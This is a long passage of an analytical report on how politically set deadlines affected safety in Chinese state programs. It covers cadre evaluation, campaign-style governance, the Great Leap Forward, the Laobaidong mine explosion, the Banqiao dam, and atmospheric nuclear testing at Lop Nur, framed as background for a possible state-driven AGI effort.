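# Safety Culture under Political Deadlines in Chinese State Technology Programs

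## How political deadlines reach Chinese state programs

Since the People's Republic was founded in 1949, the Chinese government has run many of its largest technical projects as state programs, including steel, nuclear weapons, rockets, high-speed railways and power reactors. Political leaders have often set the dates and targets. The programs' safety records range from the catastrophe of the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, to civil aviation, which now has one of the better records in the world. Analysts disagree about whether a state that mobilizes to meet political deadlines neglects safety, and about what that would mean for a Chinese push, on a political timetable, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Some expect the haste and secrecy of the worst cases to carry over, while others expect Chinese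 institutions to learn, as several did after accidents.

### Safety culture, and whose safety

A panel of experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, coined the term "safety culture" in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl reactor explosion. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the panel defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, which ensure that nuclear plant safety issues receive "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority. The agency has since widened the wording from nuclear plants to "protection and safety" in general, according to ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019). In plain terms, safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine whether people in an organization report hazards and act on them when doing so takes time or hurts their standing.

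Several of the panel's requirements bear directly on deadlines. A plant's operator must declare that safety comes first, "overriding if necessary the demands of production or project schedules". The plant must have enough staff to work without undue haste. Managers must not base rewards on output alone or punish errors in ways that lead people to hide them. Regulators must have the money, powers and freedom from interference to do their jobs.

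The Soviet nuclear industry, which also worked to state production goals, met few of these conditions. In 1986 the panel largely accepted the Soviet account of the Chernobyl accident, which blamed the operators on shift. Its 1992 review for the IAEA shifted much of the blame away from them. Engineers at another plant, Ignalina, had discovered in 1983 that inserting the control rods could briefly speed up the reaction instead of stopping it, but nobody corrected the fault. A 1975 accident at Leningrad had already exposed weaknesses in the same reactor type, but the staff at Chernobyl did not know the nature or causes of that accident. The regulator was too weak to counter pressure for production. The panel therefore found safety culture lacking in design offices and ministries as well as in the control room.

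"Safe" can mean that the mission succeeds, as when a satellite reaches orbit or a rail line opens on schedule, that workers come home unhurt, or that people outside the program, such as those living nearby or downstream, are not harmed. A program may do well on one of these outcomes and badly on another. For example, a launch may count as a complete success even though a spent rocket stage lands on a village.

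On December 23, 2003, a gas well in Kaixian County, in the southwestern municipality of Chongqing, blew out and released hydrogen sulfide over 28 villages. The gas killed more than 200 people, some of them in their sleep, and sent about 4,000 to hospital. Suttmeier (2011) recounts in *China's Management of Environmental Crises* that the drilling company, a subsidiary of a state oil corporation, had removed a critical blowout prevention valve. It then took 18 hours to ignite the gas, which would have made it relatively harmless. Officials had neither required a safety assessment of the site nor enforced the rule against houses close to the well. Suttmeier mentions no political deadline, so Kaixian is a caution against blaming every failure of a state enterprise on one.

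### Anniversaries, quotas and races

A political deadline is a date or target that political leaders set for political reasons. These deadlines take several forms, which put pressure on safety in different ways.

Some political deadlines are fixed dates, such as National Day on October 1, the Party's founding anniversary on July 1, or a Party congress. Because an anniversary can't be moved, managers whose work runs late have to give up scope, money or checking, and checking is the least visible of these to a visiting leader. The 2008 Beijing Olympics set a similar deadline. Xueguang Zhou's *Campaign-Style Mobilization as a Mechanism of Governance in China* describes how the province where he did his fieldwork sent officials to every township in the areas around Beijing to keep order, while the county sent its own people into every village. The deployments lasted several months.

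Plan quotas set a number rather than a date, though officials must reach the number by the end of the plan period. Quotas can lead officials to neglect whatever planners do not count, but planners can also set targets for protective work. *The Search for Sustainable Legitimacy* (Wang 2013) reports that Chinese authorities assigned officials quantitative environmental targets during the five-year plan for 2006 to 2010. Those officials invested heavily in pollution control and shut thousands of outdated facilities and production lines, which China's notoriously weak environmental laws had not achieved.

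In a race, the pace depends on a rival's progress, which officials may know only from estimates. The Party's proposals on technology for 2026 to 2030, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*, call on the country to "seize the commanding heights of scientific and technological development", a phrase that contains no date. Such a race can speed up whenever a competitor announces something, and it has no set date when the pressure ends.

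### The whole-nation system

Chinese leaders have a standing method for meeting such deadlines, *juguo tizhi* or the whole-nation system, in which the state concentrates its money, people and institutions on one chosen goal. Officials now refer to a "new-type" version. *Whole-of-Nation Innovation* (Groenewegen-Lau, 2024) describes the new version's purpose as steering researchers and businesses toward key technological and industrial bottlenecks.

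How new the new system is remains in dispute. Chinese scholars Xie and Hu (2021), in *新型举国体制* ("new-type whole-nation system"), argue that it keeps the old system's leadership and values but relies more on markets and is more diverse and open. According to the Party's own explanation, summarized in the Jamestown Foundation's *How Xi's 'New National System' Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment*, the government no longer monopolizes the direction of research, and firms help create national strategy as well as carry it out.

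American researchers instead emphasize centralization. Naughton et al. (2023) interpret the 2023 reorganization of science policy, which created a Central Science and Technology Commission, as Xi Jinping imposing more centralized direction after several years of bottom-up experimentation. IGCC (2025), a University of California institute on global conflict, writes that the commission brings the leadership of Chinese science almost back to its Cold War origins as a highly centralized system under the Party.

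Both descriptions can be true if firms have more say over how to reach a goal while the Party still decides what the goal is and when it must be met. The Party's control over goals and deadlines matters more for safety. Centralized control can provide money for good engineers and proper test facilities, but it also tends to put builders, funders and reviewers under one chain of command. An independent regulator of the kind the IAEA panel described then exists only if top leaders choose to protect it.

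### From Beijing to the county

Central directives are often vague, and local officials interpret them creatively, according to ITIF's *A Policymaker's Guide to China's Technology Security Strategy* (2025). Cadre evaluation gives directives force far from Beijing. Superiors score cadres, who are Party or state officials, against assigned targets, and the scores affect their promotion.

The chain starts with central plans and personnel rules. National regulations of 1993 set four criteria for judging officials: political integrity, competence, diligence and achievements. One handbook gave achievements 60 to 70 percent of the weight. The levels below Beijing are, from top to bottom, the province, prefecture, county and township. At each level the Party committee appoints, promotes and dismisses the senior officials one level down, so a county leader's career depends on the prefecture. Each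 level turns the goals it receives into targets for the level below, and can add its own.

The last link, from county to township, is the best documented. *State Capacity and Local Agent Control in China* draws on some 150 interviews that Maria Edin conducted in 12 counties between 1996 and 1999, many of them with county and township officials. Everywhere she went, township leaders signed performance contracts with the county and were personally responsible for the results. One contract in Shandong province committed a township to an output value of 700 million yuan, sales of 830 million and profits of 54 million, all taken from the county's annual plan. It also listed two investment projects by name, one of them a 20-million-yuan facility to make 8,000 tons of fire-resistant brick.

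Edin found that these targets had three ranks. Soft targets counted for little. Hard targets, usually economic, decided bonuses and affected careers. Priority targets ranked above them and carried a "one-vote veto" (*yipiao fojue*), which meant that a leader who missed one lost credit for everything else that year. Family planning and social order carried a veto nationwide. In one Zhejiang county, an embezzlement of more than 200,000 yuan, a violent death, or a demonstration of more than 50 people could trigger the social-order veto.

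The county scored and ranked its townships at the end of the year. In a middle-ranking township in southern Jiangsu, each state cadre received a bonus of 4,600 yuan for 1995, and the three leading cadres got 30 percent more. Another county praised the top 15 percent of its cadres at a public meeting and shamed the bottom 5 percent. Zhao (2016), a researcher at a center under China's cabinet, describes township governments that face inspection all year, with crowds of visitors at the end of each season.

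An official has little reason to spend effort on safety if it carries no target. Emerald's *Pressure on officials will hinder policy in China* (2018) makes the general point that heavy pressure leaves officials indifferent to areas without targets. A veto on accidents would seem to give officials a reason to prevent them, and the Chinese state has tried something close to it with yearly ceilings on accidental deaths. But a veto also heavily penalizes the official who reports an accident. In one of Edin's Shandong counties, problems with citizens' letters of complaint counted as a breach of social order and cancelled a leader's other successes. This gave leaders a reason to suppress information that their superiors relied on. Edin cites a study in which such letters supplied 80 percent of the clues about official misconduct.

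Edin's interviews are now almost thirty years old and come only from the rich coast. Zhen Wang (2018), in *Reassessing the Performance Evaluation System in the Xi Jinping Era*, argues that the ranking of soft, hard and veto targets no longer captures how evaluation works under Xi. Even in the older scheme, GDP growth was nominally a hard target but often acted as a veto target, according to The Diplomat's *Changing Cadre Incentives* (2024). Officials still seem to be personally answerable for results, though the details have changed. Zhen Wang reports that in one Hubei county in 2016, 40 percent of each leading cadre's score came directly from the result of the unit he or she ran. Beijing also keeps adding goals, most recently for carbon emissions, which have five control indicators and nine supporting ones, according to China Policy's *Carbon control indicators to evaluate Party officials*.

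A bigger gap is that state technology programs run largely through ministries, research institutes and state-owned enterprises, not townships. The heads of the large ones are also Party appointees, so the same logic of upward accountability should apply, but how strongly it applies in any one industry can only be determined from that industry's history.

### Campaigns and retrenchment

Political deadlines routinely reach state programs through evaluation. When leaders find evaluation too slow, they turn to campaign-style governance, which suspends normal procedure for short, intense mobilizations. Zhou traces this habit to the size of the country. Orders pass down a long chain, subordinates know more than their superiors and have reasons to withhold information, and over time the bureaucracy stops responding. He says campaigns begin when a crisis overwhelms routine procedures or exposes failures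 in them, or when existing procedures are unsuited to a change of policy.

His main illustration is from 1768. Rumors spread through southern China that sorcerers were stealing people's souls, and local officials judged, correctly, that these were isolated cases of no political importance. The emperor took their silence for a cover-up of rebellion and set the whole bureaucracy hunting for conspirators. The campaign made it dangerous for officials to stand by their judgment, so they dropped it and followed the decrees. By November it was clear that no conspiracy existed, and the emperor called off the hunt and punished some senior officials as scapegoats.

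Campaigns are meant to overcome routine, so they suspend routine checks. Ordinary administration divides work among departments, each with its own rules, and officials can use any of those rules to hold things up. A campaign cuts across the departments and binds them into what Zhou calls a tightly coupled system, in which every level responds quickly to the top. In the bureaucracy that the German sociologist Max Weber described, written rules constrain officials but also protect them from arbitrary bosses. Zhou contrasts this with China, where officials depend far more on a superior's personal judgment. He does not discuss engineering, but his account fairly clearly implies that an inspector may be entitled to withhold her signature but have no protection if she does.

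Campaigns can also promote safety. Zhou's examples of national mobilization include workplace safety drives, which can put mine and factory managers on alert for a few months. The difficulty is keeping them alert after a drive ends.

Campaigns end because no government can sustain the attention and resources they consume. This makes them "partial, selective and temporary", according to the Harvard-Yenching Institute's review of Zhou's *中国国家治理的制度逻辑*. They also end because they get out of control, as officials go too far to show loyalty or use the moment to settle scores. The emperor complained in 1768 that when he was strict in one or two cases, all his officials would "scurry to be strict". Leaders then return to routine, often through retrenchment, in which they cut targets, halt projects and restore controls. Zhou argues in *The Logic of Governance in China* that these policy cycles are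 an obstacle to professionalism and the rule of law.

Retrenchment brings the checks back, but it can also undo what a safety drive built. Suttmeier found this pattern in Chinese disaster response, which he saw as strong at rapid mobilization but weak at reducing risk beforehand. China had set up a permanent emergency management office in 2005, but when heavy snow began to hit the south on January 10, 2008, the office did not act until January 22. By January 28 the government had decided to replace it with a special command center. Such centers get ministries to cooperate during a crisis, but they disband afterward, and prevention goes back to the same fragmented agencies.

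### How a warning fades on the way up

Campaigns need a directed narrative, and the China Media Project calls information control crucial to this style of rule. Censorship is only part of the problem, though, because warnings can also disappear without anyone lying.

Suppose a state company is building a chemical plant that provincial leaders have promised Beijing will open on October 1. Six weeks before the date, an engineer tests 40 welds on a high-pressure line and finds cracks in six. She writes that the other 300 welds need testing, which will take ten weeks. The workshop head truthfully tells the plant director that his crew has repaired six cracked welds, but he leaves out the 300 untested ones. The director tells the county that the plant has found and corrected some welding defects. County officials report to the prefecture that there were normal quality issues, now under control.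 The prefecture adds the plant to a list of projects on schedule, and the province passes the list to Beijing.

Five people rewrote the message, and each trimmed a little. If each had a 90 percent chance of keeping the warning intact, Beijing would receive it intact 59 percent of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). If the October date lowers each person's chance to 70 percent, the figure falls to 17 percent. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how a deadline that presses on everyone in the chain turns a modest loss of candor at each step into a large one at the top.

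Real officials sometimes overstate problems instead of understating them. In Zhou's account of 1768, a magistrate who reported a false alarm looked foolish, and one who stayed silent risked a charge of concealment. Suttmeier describes a similar calculation among modern officials, who may understate an incident to protect local authorities or overstate it as a precaution in case it gets worse. Their superiors therefore cannot take the reports at face value.

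Delay can also cause harm. On November 13, 2005, an explosion at a state-owned chemical plant in Jilin, in the northeast, killed five people and released about 100 tons of benzene into the Songhua River. Officials in Harbin, the large city downstream, learned of the benzene on November 18 but did not shut off the city's water supply until November 22.

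## Great Leap Forward industrial targets, 1958 to 1962

Mao Zedong, chairman of the Chinese Communist Party, launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 as a mass campaign to industrialize China within a few years. On January 1 of that year, the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, called on China to catch up with Britain in fifteen years and with the United States in twenty to thirty. Steel output became the main measure of progress. Leaders soon raised production quotas much faster than this timetable required.

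### Doubling the steel target

China made 5.35 million tons of steel in 1957. Premier Zhou Enlai had proposed in 1956 raising annual output to 10.5 to 12 million tons by 1962. In his *Report on the Proposals for the Second Five Year Plan* (1956), he also said that some construction units "concerned themselves only with speed", and that the results were poor work, waste and many accidents. Mao regarded such caution as a political error, and in May 1958 Zhou and several colleagues criticized themselves for it at a Party congress.

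The 1958 steel target rose from 6.2 million tons in January to 7 million in March, 8.2 million in early June and 11 million by June 19. That day Mao asked the metallurgy minister, Wang Heshou, why the country could not double its output. Wang hinted that this would be difficult, then agreed. In late August the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, met at Beidaihe and settled on 10.7 million tons, twice the 1957 figure. Before the meeting ended, the provincial secretaries responsible for steel went to see Mao and guaranteed their targets one by one. All Chinese newspapers published the decision on September 1, with four months of the year left, according to *Round the Week* (1959), a column in the official magazine *Peking Review*.

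A planning method that Mao had endorsed early in the year raised targets even without new orders. Beijing kept two plans, a published one that it had to fulfill and a higher one that it hoped to fulfill. The higher plan became the minimum for the provinces, which then added a higher plan of their own. In March, Beijing's two steel targets were 6.2 and 7 million tons, a gap of 13 percent. If prefectures and counties had copied the method and each level had added another 13 percent, the county's minimum would have been 44 percent above Beijing's.

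Provincial leaders also learned that a modest target could look disloyal. Anhui had planned to move 800 million cubic meters of earth and stone for water projects and then doubled the figure. Mao, in *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, called the first number opportunism and the second Marxism. Yang (1958), in *Work Report of the Honan Committee of the Chinese Communist Party*, claimed a much larger increase in Henan's pig iron output, from 3,600 tons to 2 million tons in one year.

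### What the furnaces made

Wagner, in *Background to the Great Leap Forward in Iron and Steel*, distinguishes three kinds of furnace that most accounts group together as "backyard furnaces". The metallurgy ministry had designed small modern blast furnaces, and engineers at a 1957 conference largely approved of them for supplying local needs. A few regions had never stopped making iron by traditional methods, and their furnaces produced usable metal. In September 1958, Mao visited a small traditional works in Anhui and called on everyone to make iron and steel. Peasants with no training began building the third kind, which the propaganda called furnaces of the masses.

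Running a small furnace well took a long apprenticeship, in which workers learned to judge the process by sound, smell and color. Furnaces that burned mineral coal also tended to make iron with too much sulfur for steelmaking. Many of the engineers who could have predicted this had lost their posts in the Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957, a purge of people who had criticized the Party.

The clearest figures on usable output come from Zhou Enlai's report of August 1959, which covers pig iron, the raw iron that mills make into steel. Zhou put 1958 output at 13.69 million tons, of which modern plants made 9.5 million. He excluded another 4 to 5 million tons that was fit only for simple farm tools. If the excluded iron all came from small furnaces, as seems likely, about half of what those furnaces made was useless for steel. The real share may have been higher, because the government was still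 defending the campaign when it published these numbers. Wagner adds that some of the iron left rusting for years may have been sound metal that nobody could transport. The mass furnaces lasted only a couple of months, and he considers the steel drive a failure but not the catastrophe that many writers describe.

The industrial drive did more damage by taking workers away from farming. *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001) shows that the farm labor force fell by 38 million between 1957 and 1958. In some places grain rotted in the fields.

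### False harvests and real quotas

Officials competed over grain as they did over steel. Cai Mingliang (2010), in *全民大煉鋼鐵* ("everyone makes steel"), remembers working as a rural official in Jiangxi province, where his district was aiming for 1,000 jin (500 kilograms) of grain per mu, a fifteenth of a hectare. News then arrived that another county had harvested tens of thousands of jin per mu. Its farmers had moved the rice plant by plant from several fields into one.

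The government forecast a national harvest of 525 million tons for 1958 and then claimed 375 million. It cut the figure to 250 million in August 1959 and to 200 million in 1979. The 1957 harvest had been 195 million.

These claims mattered because Beijing based its grain purchases on them. Officials had to collect 80 to 90 percent of the surplus they had reported, according to *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025). An and colleagues quote the journalist Jasper Becker on Guangshan county in Henan, where officials reported a harvest of 239,280 tons and set the levy at 75,500. The levy was less than a third of the reported harvest but 85 percent of the real one, which was 88,392 tons. Officials collected 62,500 tons and then began a brutal campaign against peasants whom they accused of hiding the rest.

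An and colleagues built a model to test whether these policies could produce such a collapse. A peasant's capacity for work this year, *h*, depends on last year's capacity and on the food eaten since, *c*:

*h*(*t*) = δ*h*(*t*−1) + *c*(*t*)

Here δ is the fraction of last year's capacity that survives, and *c* is the grain the state left behind after the previous harvest. In one simulation, the planner believes that collective farming has raised productivity by 40 percent when it has cut it by 5 percent, so he moves workers into industry and takes more grain. Output falls at once, then falls further the next year because hungry people cannot work as hard. In another simulation, the planner knows the true yields but becomes less patient, valuing this year's industrial output more and next year's less, and the harvest still collapses. A political deadline acts much like this loss of patience,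 and combining it with the false belief makes the result far worse.

Chinese officials long blamed the weather for the fall in grain output. In a 2001 draft of *The Great Leap Forward*, Li and Yang attributed 16 percent of the fall to weather and more than 80 percent to excessive procurement and the diversion of labor. In the published version, they lowered the share due to these policies to 61 percent.

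Researchers disagree about why officials exaggerated. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, pointed to ambition. They reported that provinces took more grain when their leaders were alternate members of the Party's Central Committee, who could still hope for promotion to full membership. But the American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023) warned that errors made the article's core findings unreliable and that the original data were unavailable. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, used a different method and again found that rank affected procurement. In a draft paper, He and Wu point to fear. Across about 1,400 counties, they found that those with more victims in the 1957 purge later reported more inflated harvests, took more grain and had more famine deaths. Though unfinished, their paper has a stronger design, because it also compares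 counties that differed in purge intensity only because of when Communist forces occupied them during the civil war.

### Lushan and the famine

Leaders began to moderate the campaign in early 1959, as news of the food shortage reached them. That summer they met at Lushan, where Defense Minister Peng Dehuai openly criticized Mao's policies. Mao deposed Peng and his supporters. Yet the leaders recognized that the targets were too high. Mao (1959) opened *Talk At The 8th Plenary Session Of The CPC 8th Central Committee* with the question of revising them, and noted that a majority had refused at an earlier meeting.

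Party leaders cut the targets but punished a critic who had said they were wrong. A new drive against "rightists" followed, and the Leap intensified again. According to Time's *Red China* (1959), official statisticians were already announcing by October 1959 that the country would beat its reduced plan, with steel production up 67 percent and coal up 72 percent. In the model of An and colleagues, delaying the reversal of policy by a year makes the collapse in output deeper and longer. Officials who had exaggerated were punished more lightly. Xu Ming's study of Henan follows Wu Zhipu, the leader who had made the province the campaign's showcase. About two million people starved there, but the Party only transferred him to a post of equal rank elsewhere.

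Demographers estimate the famine's death toll by reconstructing total deaths from censuses and subtracting the number expected in normal years, because nobody counted the dead at the time. In a population of about 650 million, changing the assumed normal death rate by one per thousand changes the three-year total by about 2 million. An and colleagues cite demographic studies by Ashton and colleagues, Peng and Yao, whose estimates range from 18.5 million to 30 million premature deaths between 1959 and 1961. He and Wu use about 30 million, or 5 percent of the population. The historian Frank Dikötter, working from Party archives, estimated at least 45 million. Published estimates range from 3.5 million to 55 million. The lowest is based on treating much of the missing population as an error in household registration.

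### Laobaidong

The campaign also killed miners. Coal output had to keep pace with steel, and the 1959 target of 380 million tons was nearly three times 1957 output. Wright's *Workers' Peril in the Workers' State* reports that mine deaths rose from around 600 a year in the mid-1950s to more than 6,000 in 1960. The death rate in large state mines rose from around four per million tons to almost fourteen, so higher output explains only part of the increase in deaths.

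On May 9, 1960, a spark ignited coal dust in the Laobaidong colliery at Datong, Shanxi province, with 912 workers underground. The official toll was 684 deaths, though a vice-minister later suggested that more than 800 people may have died. Wright traces the disaster to the production drive. Managers had scheduled May 9 as a "high production day". The mine's planned output was almost 150,000 tons, but its capacity was only 90,000. Cadres used ration tickets to force miners into extra shifts. The workforce had grown from 1,978 in 1955 to 6,994, and many of the newcomers had no training. Coal dust lay up to 30 centimeters deep, and managers had lifted the ban on welding underground and allowed welding contests there. The Datong mines' Party committee had told workers that production came first where it conflicted with safety.

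An old miner who had survived an explosion elsewhere knew the danger but did not dare refuse to go down. News of the mine's explosion traveled quickly. Zhou Enlai kept Mao informed, and the government sent more than 1,000 troops. Investigators spent a year looking for saboteurs and found none, but officials still politically denounced 709 people and replaced 398 cadres. The final report blamed mine managers and did not mention the production targets.

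Leaders classified the disaster as top secret, and the press did not cover it. Brief references began to appear in 1982, and the first detailed account reached the public about forty years after the explosion.

### Banqiao

Bad decisions can go unnoticed much longer in a dam than in a mine. In the 1950s the government quickly built reservoirs across Henan. Chen Xing, a hydrologist who helped design the Banqiao dam, criticized the policy and recommended twelve sluice gates, the openings that release floodwater. Officials cut the number to five. They also reduced safety features at other dams he had worked on, and eventually removed him. They brought him back in 1961, after problems appeared, then removed him again when he kept objecting.

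In August 1975 Typhoon Nina brought extreme rain to Henan, and Banqiao and 61 other dams failed. Estimates of the death toll range from 26,000 to 240,000, depending largely on how many later deaths from hunger and disease are included. The government kept the toll secret until 2005.

The collapse of the Banqiao dam was only partly a consequence of the Leap. Workers first built the dam in the early 1950s, and nobody can show that seven more gates would have saved it from such a storm. But omitting the gates was a silent failure, one that causes no obvious damage when it happens, and officials had twice dismissed the engineer most likely to keep reminding them of it.

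### Retrenchment, and what carries over

The famine forced the government to retreat. It cut grain procurement in 1960 and sent tens of millions of people back to the countryside. It moved accounting from the communes to groups of usually fewer than 100 households. It had previously exported grain, but from 1961 it imported an average of 4.2 million tons a year. Steel output fell in 1961 to near its level before the campaign. In February 1962 Zhou Enlai gave a speech whose title in his *Selected Works* begins "Speak the truth". Mine safety agencies returned under the slogan "safety first", which officials had denounced as dogmatism during the Leap. Wright considers Laobaidong an important reason for their return.

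Questioning a target remained dangerous, however. A second report on Laobaidong, in 1963, still praised the "correct leadership" of the upper levels of the Party and blamed local officials. During the Cultural Revolution, the safety agencies disappeared again. The death rate in large state mines rose from around four per million tons in the mid-1960s to over seven in 1970.

The famine itself is a poor guide to what a Chinese technology program could do now. Rural people in 1957 had so little to spare that a few bad decisions starved them, and China today is far richer. Professional engineers now do the work that Mao gave to peasants, and by 2019 the recorded death rate in coal mines had fallen to 2 percent of its level in the early 2000s. Beijing can also check many local claims without asking county officials. The Party still sets the goals and can still punish critics, but no purge on the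 scale of 1957 preceded its recent technology drives.

The reporting loop is more likely to recur because it does not depend on poverty or ignorance. Officials are judged on the numbers they report, and their superiors use those numbers to set the next targets. Errors last longer when other people cannot easily check the numbers. Iron is easy to weigh and test, yet the government did not admit until August 1959 that millions of tons were unfit for steel. The Banqiao dam had too few gates, and no one corrected this before it failed.

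## Atmospheric nuclear testing at Lop Nur, 1964 to 1980

The nuclear weapons program ran through the same famine years as the steel campaign, under the same leaders, and it produced the weapons they wanted. China started the program in January 1955 and exploded its first atomic bomb on October 16, 1964, at Lop Nur, a dried-up salt lake in the desert of Xinjiang, in the far northwest. It exploded a hydrogen bomb less than three years later. The program continued testing in the open air until 1980, and the Chinese government has never published an estimate of how many people the fallout harmed.

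### Who set the dates

In 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a sample atomic bomb. It withdrew the promise in June 1959, and the Chinese named their first device 596 after that month. Some officials then wanted to stop the costly program. According to The Star's *How China used a 'paper tiger' to emerge as a nuclear weapon* (2024), the argument ended in July 1960, when Mao told his colleagues to be determined to work on the most advanced technologies. A year later the Chinese Communist Party Central Committee (1961) ordered other ministries to hand over engineers, factories and schools to the nuclear ministry, an early use of the whole-nation system. In November 1962 the leaders created a special commission under Zhou Enlai to speed up the first explosion.

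Strategic concerns and the weather, rather than an anniversary, seem to have determined the date of the first test. In his *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong on the Nuclear Explosion* (1964), written on September 21, Zhou Enlai offered three choices: test between mid-October and early November, wait until the following spring, or postpone further so that the test fitted in with new bases and missile production. The leaders chose the earliest option. They had a strategic reason to hurry, because intelligence reports that summer suggested that the United States, or even the Soviet Union, might act against the program. In a second letter, of October 11 (1964), Zhou told Mao that the commanders at the site would pick a day between October 15 and 20 according to the weather.

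The hydrogen bomb had a much more political timetable. Harvard physicist Hui Zhang (2024) reconstructs it from Chinese memoirs and histories in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*. Seventeen days after the first atomic test, Zhou Enlai asked the responsible minister, Liu Jie, when the hydrogen bomb would be ready. Liu said three to five years. Zhou replied that five years was too long, and Mao later said three was too slow. In February 1965 the ministry set 1968 as the target year. Liu explained that meeting it would make China the fastest nuclear power to go from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb.

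After a small hydrogen device worked in December 1966, program leaders scheduled a full-size test for National Day, October 1, 1967. Then Peng Huanwu, a deputy director of the weapons academy, guessed that France would test its own hydrogen bomb that year. The scientists moved the test up to July 1, took "being ahead of France" as their slogan, and dropped the bomb on June 17. France did not test a hydrogen bomb until August 1968.

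When the work fell behind, the leaders lowered the technical goals. The original goal was a warhead that weighed about one metric ton and had a yield of one megaton, the force of a million tons of TNT. By July 1965 the designers knew they could not do this in one step, so the ministry let them build an aircraft bomb weighing up to eight tons. They could not reach a megaton without plutonium, which would not arrive until 1968, so the commission settled for 700 kilotons.

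The designers also caught their own mistakes. In Shanghai that autumn a computer run suddenly gave a yield of three megatons, and people cheered. Colleagues checked the run and found that a programmer had entered twenty times too much fuel. An official in the steel campaign would have had good reason to pass such a number up to Beijing. The physicists knew that a test would expose it. (The error turned out to be useful, because it pointed them toward compressing the fuel to a high density.)

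### Zhou Enlai's rule

Zhou Enlai told the test teams to be serious and conscientious, thorough and meticulous, steady and reliable, and to make sure that nothing at all went wrong (*wanwu yishi*). Chinese engineers still quote this sixteen-character rule. It does not define what counts as going wrong, which could include a failed explosion, an injured technician or a contaminated village.

The program's leaders prepared carefully for the mission. For the 1967 test, the factory made eight bombs. Four were weighted dummies for training the aircrew, two carried instruments for a full rehearsal, and two were live, one of them a spare. The designers had also kept an older type of bomb in development in case the new principle failed. Commanders also called off the second atomic test on the morning of May 8, 1965, because high-altitude winds had shifted, as Zhou reported in his *Letter from Zhou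 Enlai to Mao Zedong on the Nuclear Test* (1965). He did not explain whether the wind threatened the accuracy of the drop or the people beneath the cloud. An aircraft dropped the bomb on May 14.

Fuldapocalypse Fiction's *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapons Development and Testing* (2026), a blogger's review of a new book by Zhang, mentions a bomb that would not release from its attack aircraft and a test that failed because the parachutes did not work.

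The staff got some protection. The 1961 decision set up a bureau for radiation hygiene in the health ministry and moved about 20 medical researchers and 30 senior physicians to the nuclear ministry. Workers at the uranium enrichment plant in Lanzhou rehearsed for accidents before they started it up, according to China's official history of its nuclear industry, translated in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988). But according to Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*, nobody told the soldiers who supplied the test site about the risks of radiation, probably for reasons of secrecy.

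Weapons safety also lagged far behind weapons design. Reed (2008), in *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996*, recounts a 1990 tour by American weapons scientists, whose hosts admitted that Chinese warheads were not "one point safe". An accidental detonation of the conventional explosive could therefore have produced some nuclear yield.

Political persecution probably harmed the staff more than radiation did. Zhao reports that between 1969 and 1971, during the Cultural Revolution, about 80 percent of managers in the weapons complex and about 90 percent of its senior and mid-level scientists and technicians suffered persecution. Wu Jilin, who ran the main research and manufacturing base, died as a result. Yet the purge caused no obvious delay, in part because a few months before the Cultural Revolution began, the deputy minister had committed the program to the hydrogen bomb design that later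 succeeded.

The test of December 28, 1966 provides the best evidence of how the program treated residents. Its planners wanted precise measurements at low cost, so they used a 102-meter steel tower that had served as a backup for the first atomic test. A bomb that explodes so close to the ground draws soil into the fireball, and the soil falls back as radioactive dust. The planners knew this and hoped to cut the fallout by about two thirds. They reduced the bomb's yield, paved a circle 50 meters in radius with crushed stone and concrete, and added a ring of stone out to 230 meters. People in the program were evidently thinking about contamination and could spend money on it, but only after others had chosen a type of test that produced more fallout.

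China first tested a bomb underground in September 1969 but continued testing in the atmosphere for another eleven years. It already had the hydrogen bomb by 1969, so it is hard to attribute these later atmospheric tests to the 1968 deadline.

### How many tests, and how dirty

China is usually said to have carried out 45 nuclear tests, all at Lop Nur. *Summary of Health and Environmental Impacts of Nuclear Testing* (Makhijani and Ruff, 2022), written for a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, lists 23 in the atmosphere and 22 underground. Other writers give 22 atmospheric tests. One likely reason is that they overlook the first test, which Nuclear Risks' *Lop Nor, China* lists separately from 22 atmospheric and 22 underground tests. Zhang's book gives a total of 46, and totals could also differ depending on whether a failed drop is included.

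The atmospheric tests had a combined yield of about 20.7 megatons, roughly 5 percent of what all countries exploded in the air. Fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, supplied about 12.7 megatons of this. That part matters most for health because fission leaves behind most of the radioactive debris. Where the debris lands depends heavily on the height of the explosion. American weapons scientists use a rule of thumb for the height, *H*, below which a burst causes serious local fallout:

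*H* ≈ 55 × *W*^0.4

Here *H* is in meters and *W* is the yield in kilotons. The 1966 tower bomb yielded 122 kilotons, which gives a height of about 375 meters. It exploded at 102 meters, well inside the dirty range. The 1967 hydrogen bomb yielded 3,300 kilotons, which gives about 1,400 meters, and it exploded above that height, at 2,930 meters.

### Takada's 194,000 deaths

The most widely quoted estimate of the harm comes from Jun Takada, a Japanese physicist. As Scientific American reported in *Did China's Nuclear Tests Kill Thousands and Doom Future Generations?*, he built a computer model of the fallout using Soviet records of explosion size and wind speed, and radiation levels measured in Kazakhstan between 1995 and 2002. The Chinese government would not let him into the country, so he extended the model across the border and combined it with Xinjiang's population density. He concluded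 that 194,000 people would have died of acute radiation exposure and that about 1.2 million had received doses high enough to cause leukemia, other cancers or fetal damage. He called this a conservative minimum.

Takada's model contains no measurements from the places where he thinks people died. It also appears to assume that the large bombs exploded at ground level, as public data then suggested, and a conference paper he gave in 2008 was explicitly about surface explosions. Zhang's newer work puts the megaton tests at roughly 3,000 meters or higher, apart from one at about 2,000. Even that one was above the height that the rule of thumb gives for a four-megaton bomb, the largest China tested. Zhao concludes that Takada's numbers "likely need substantial downward revision".

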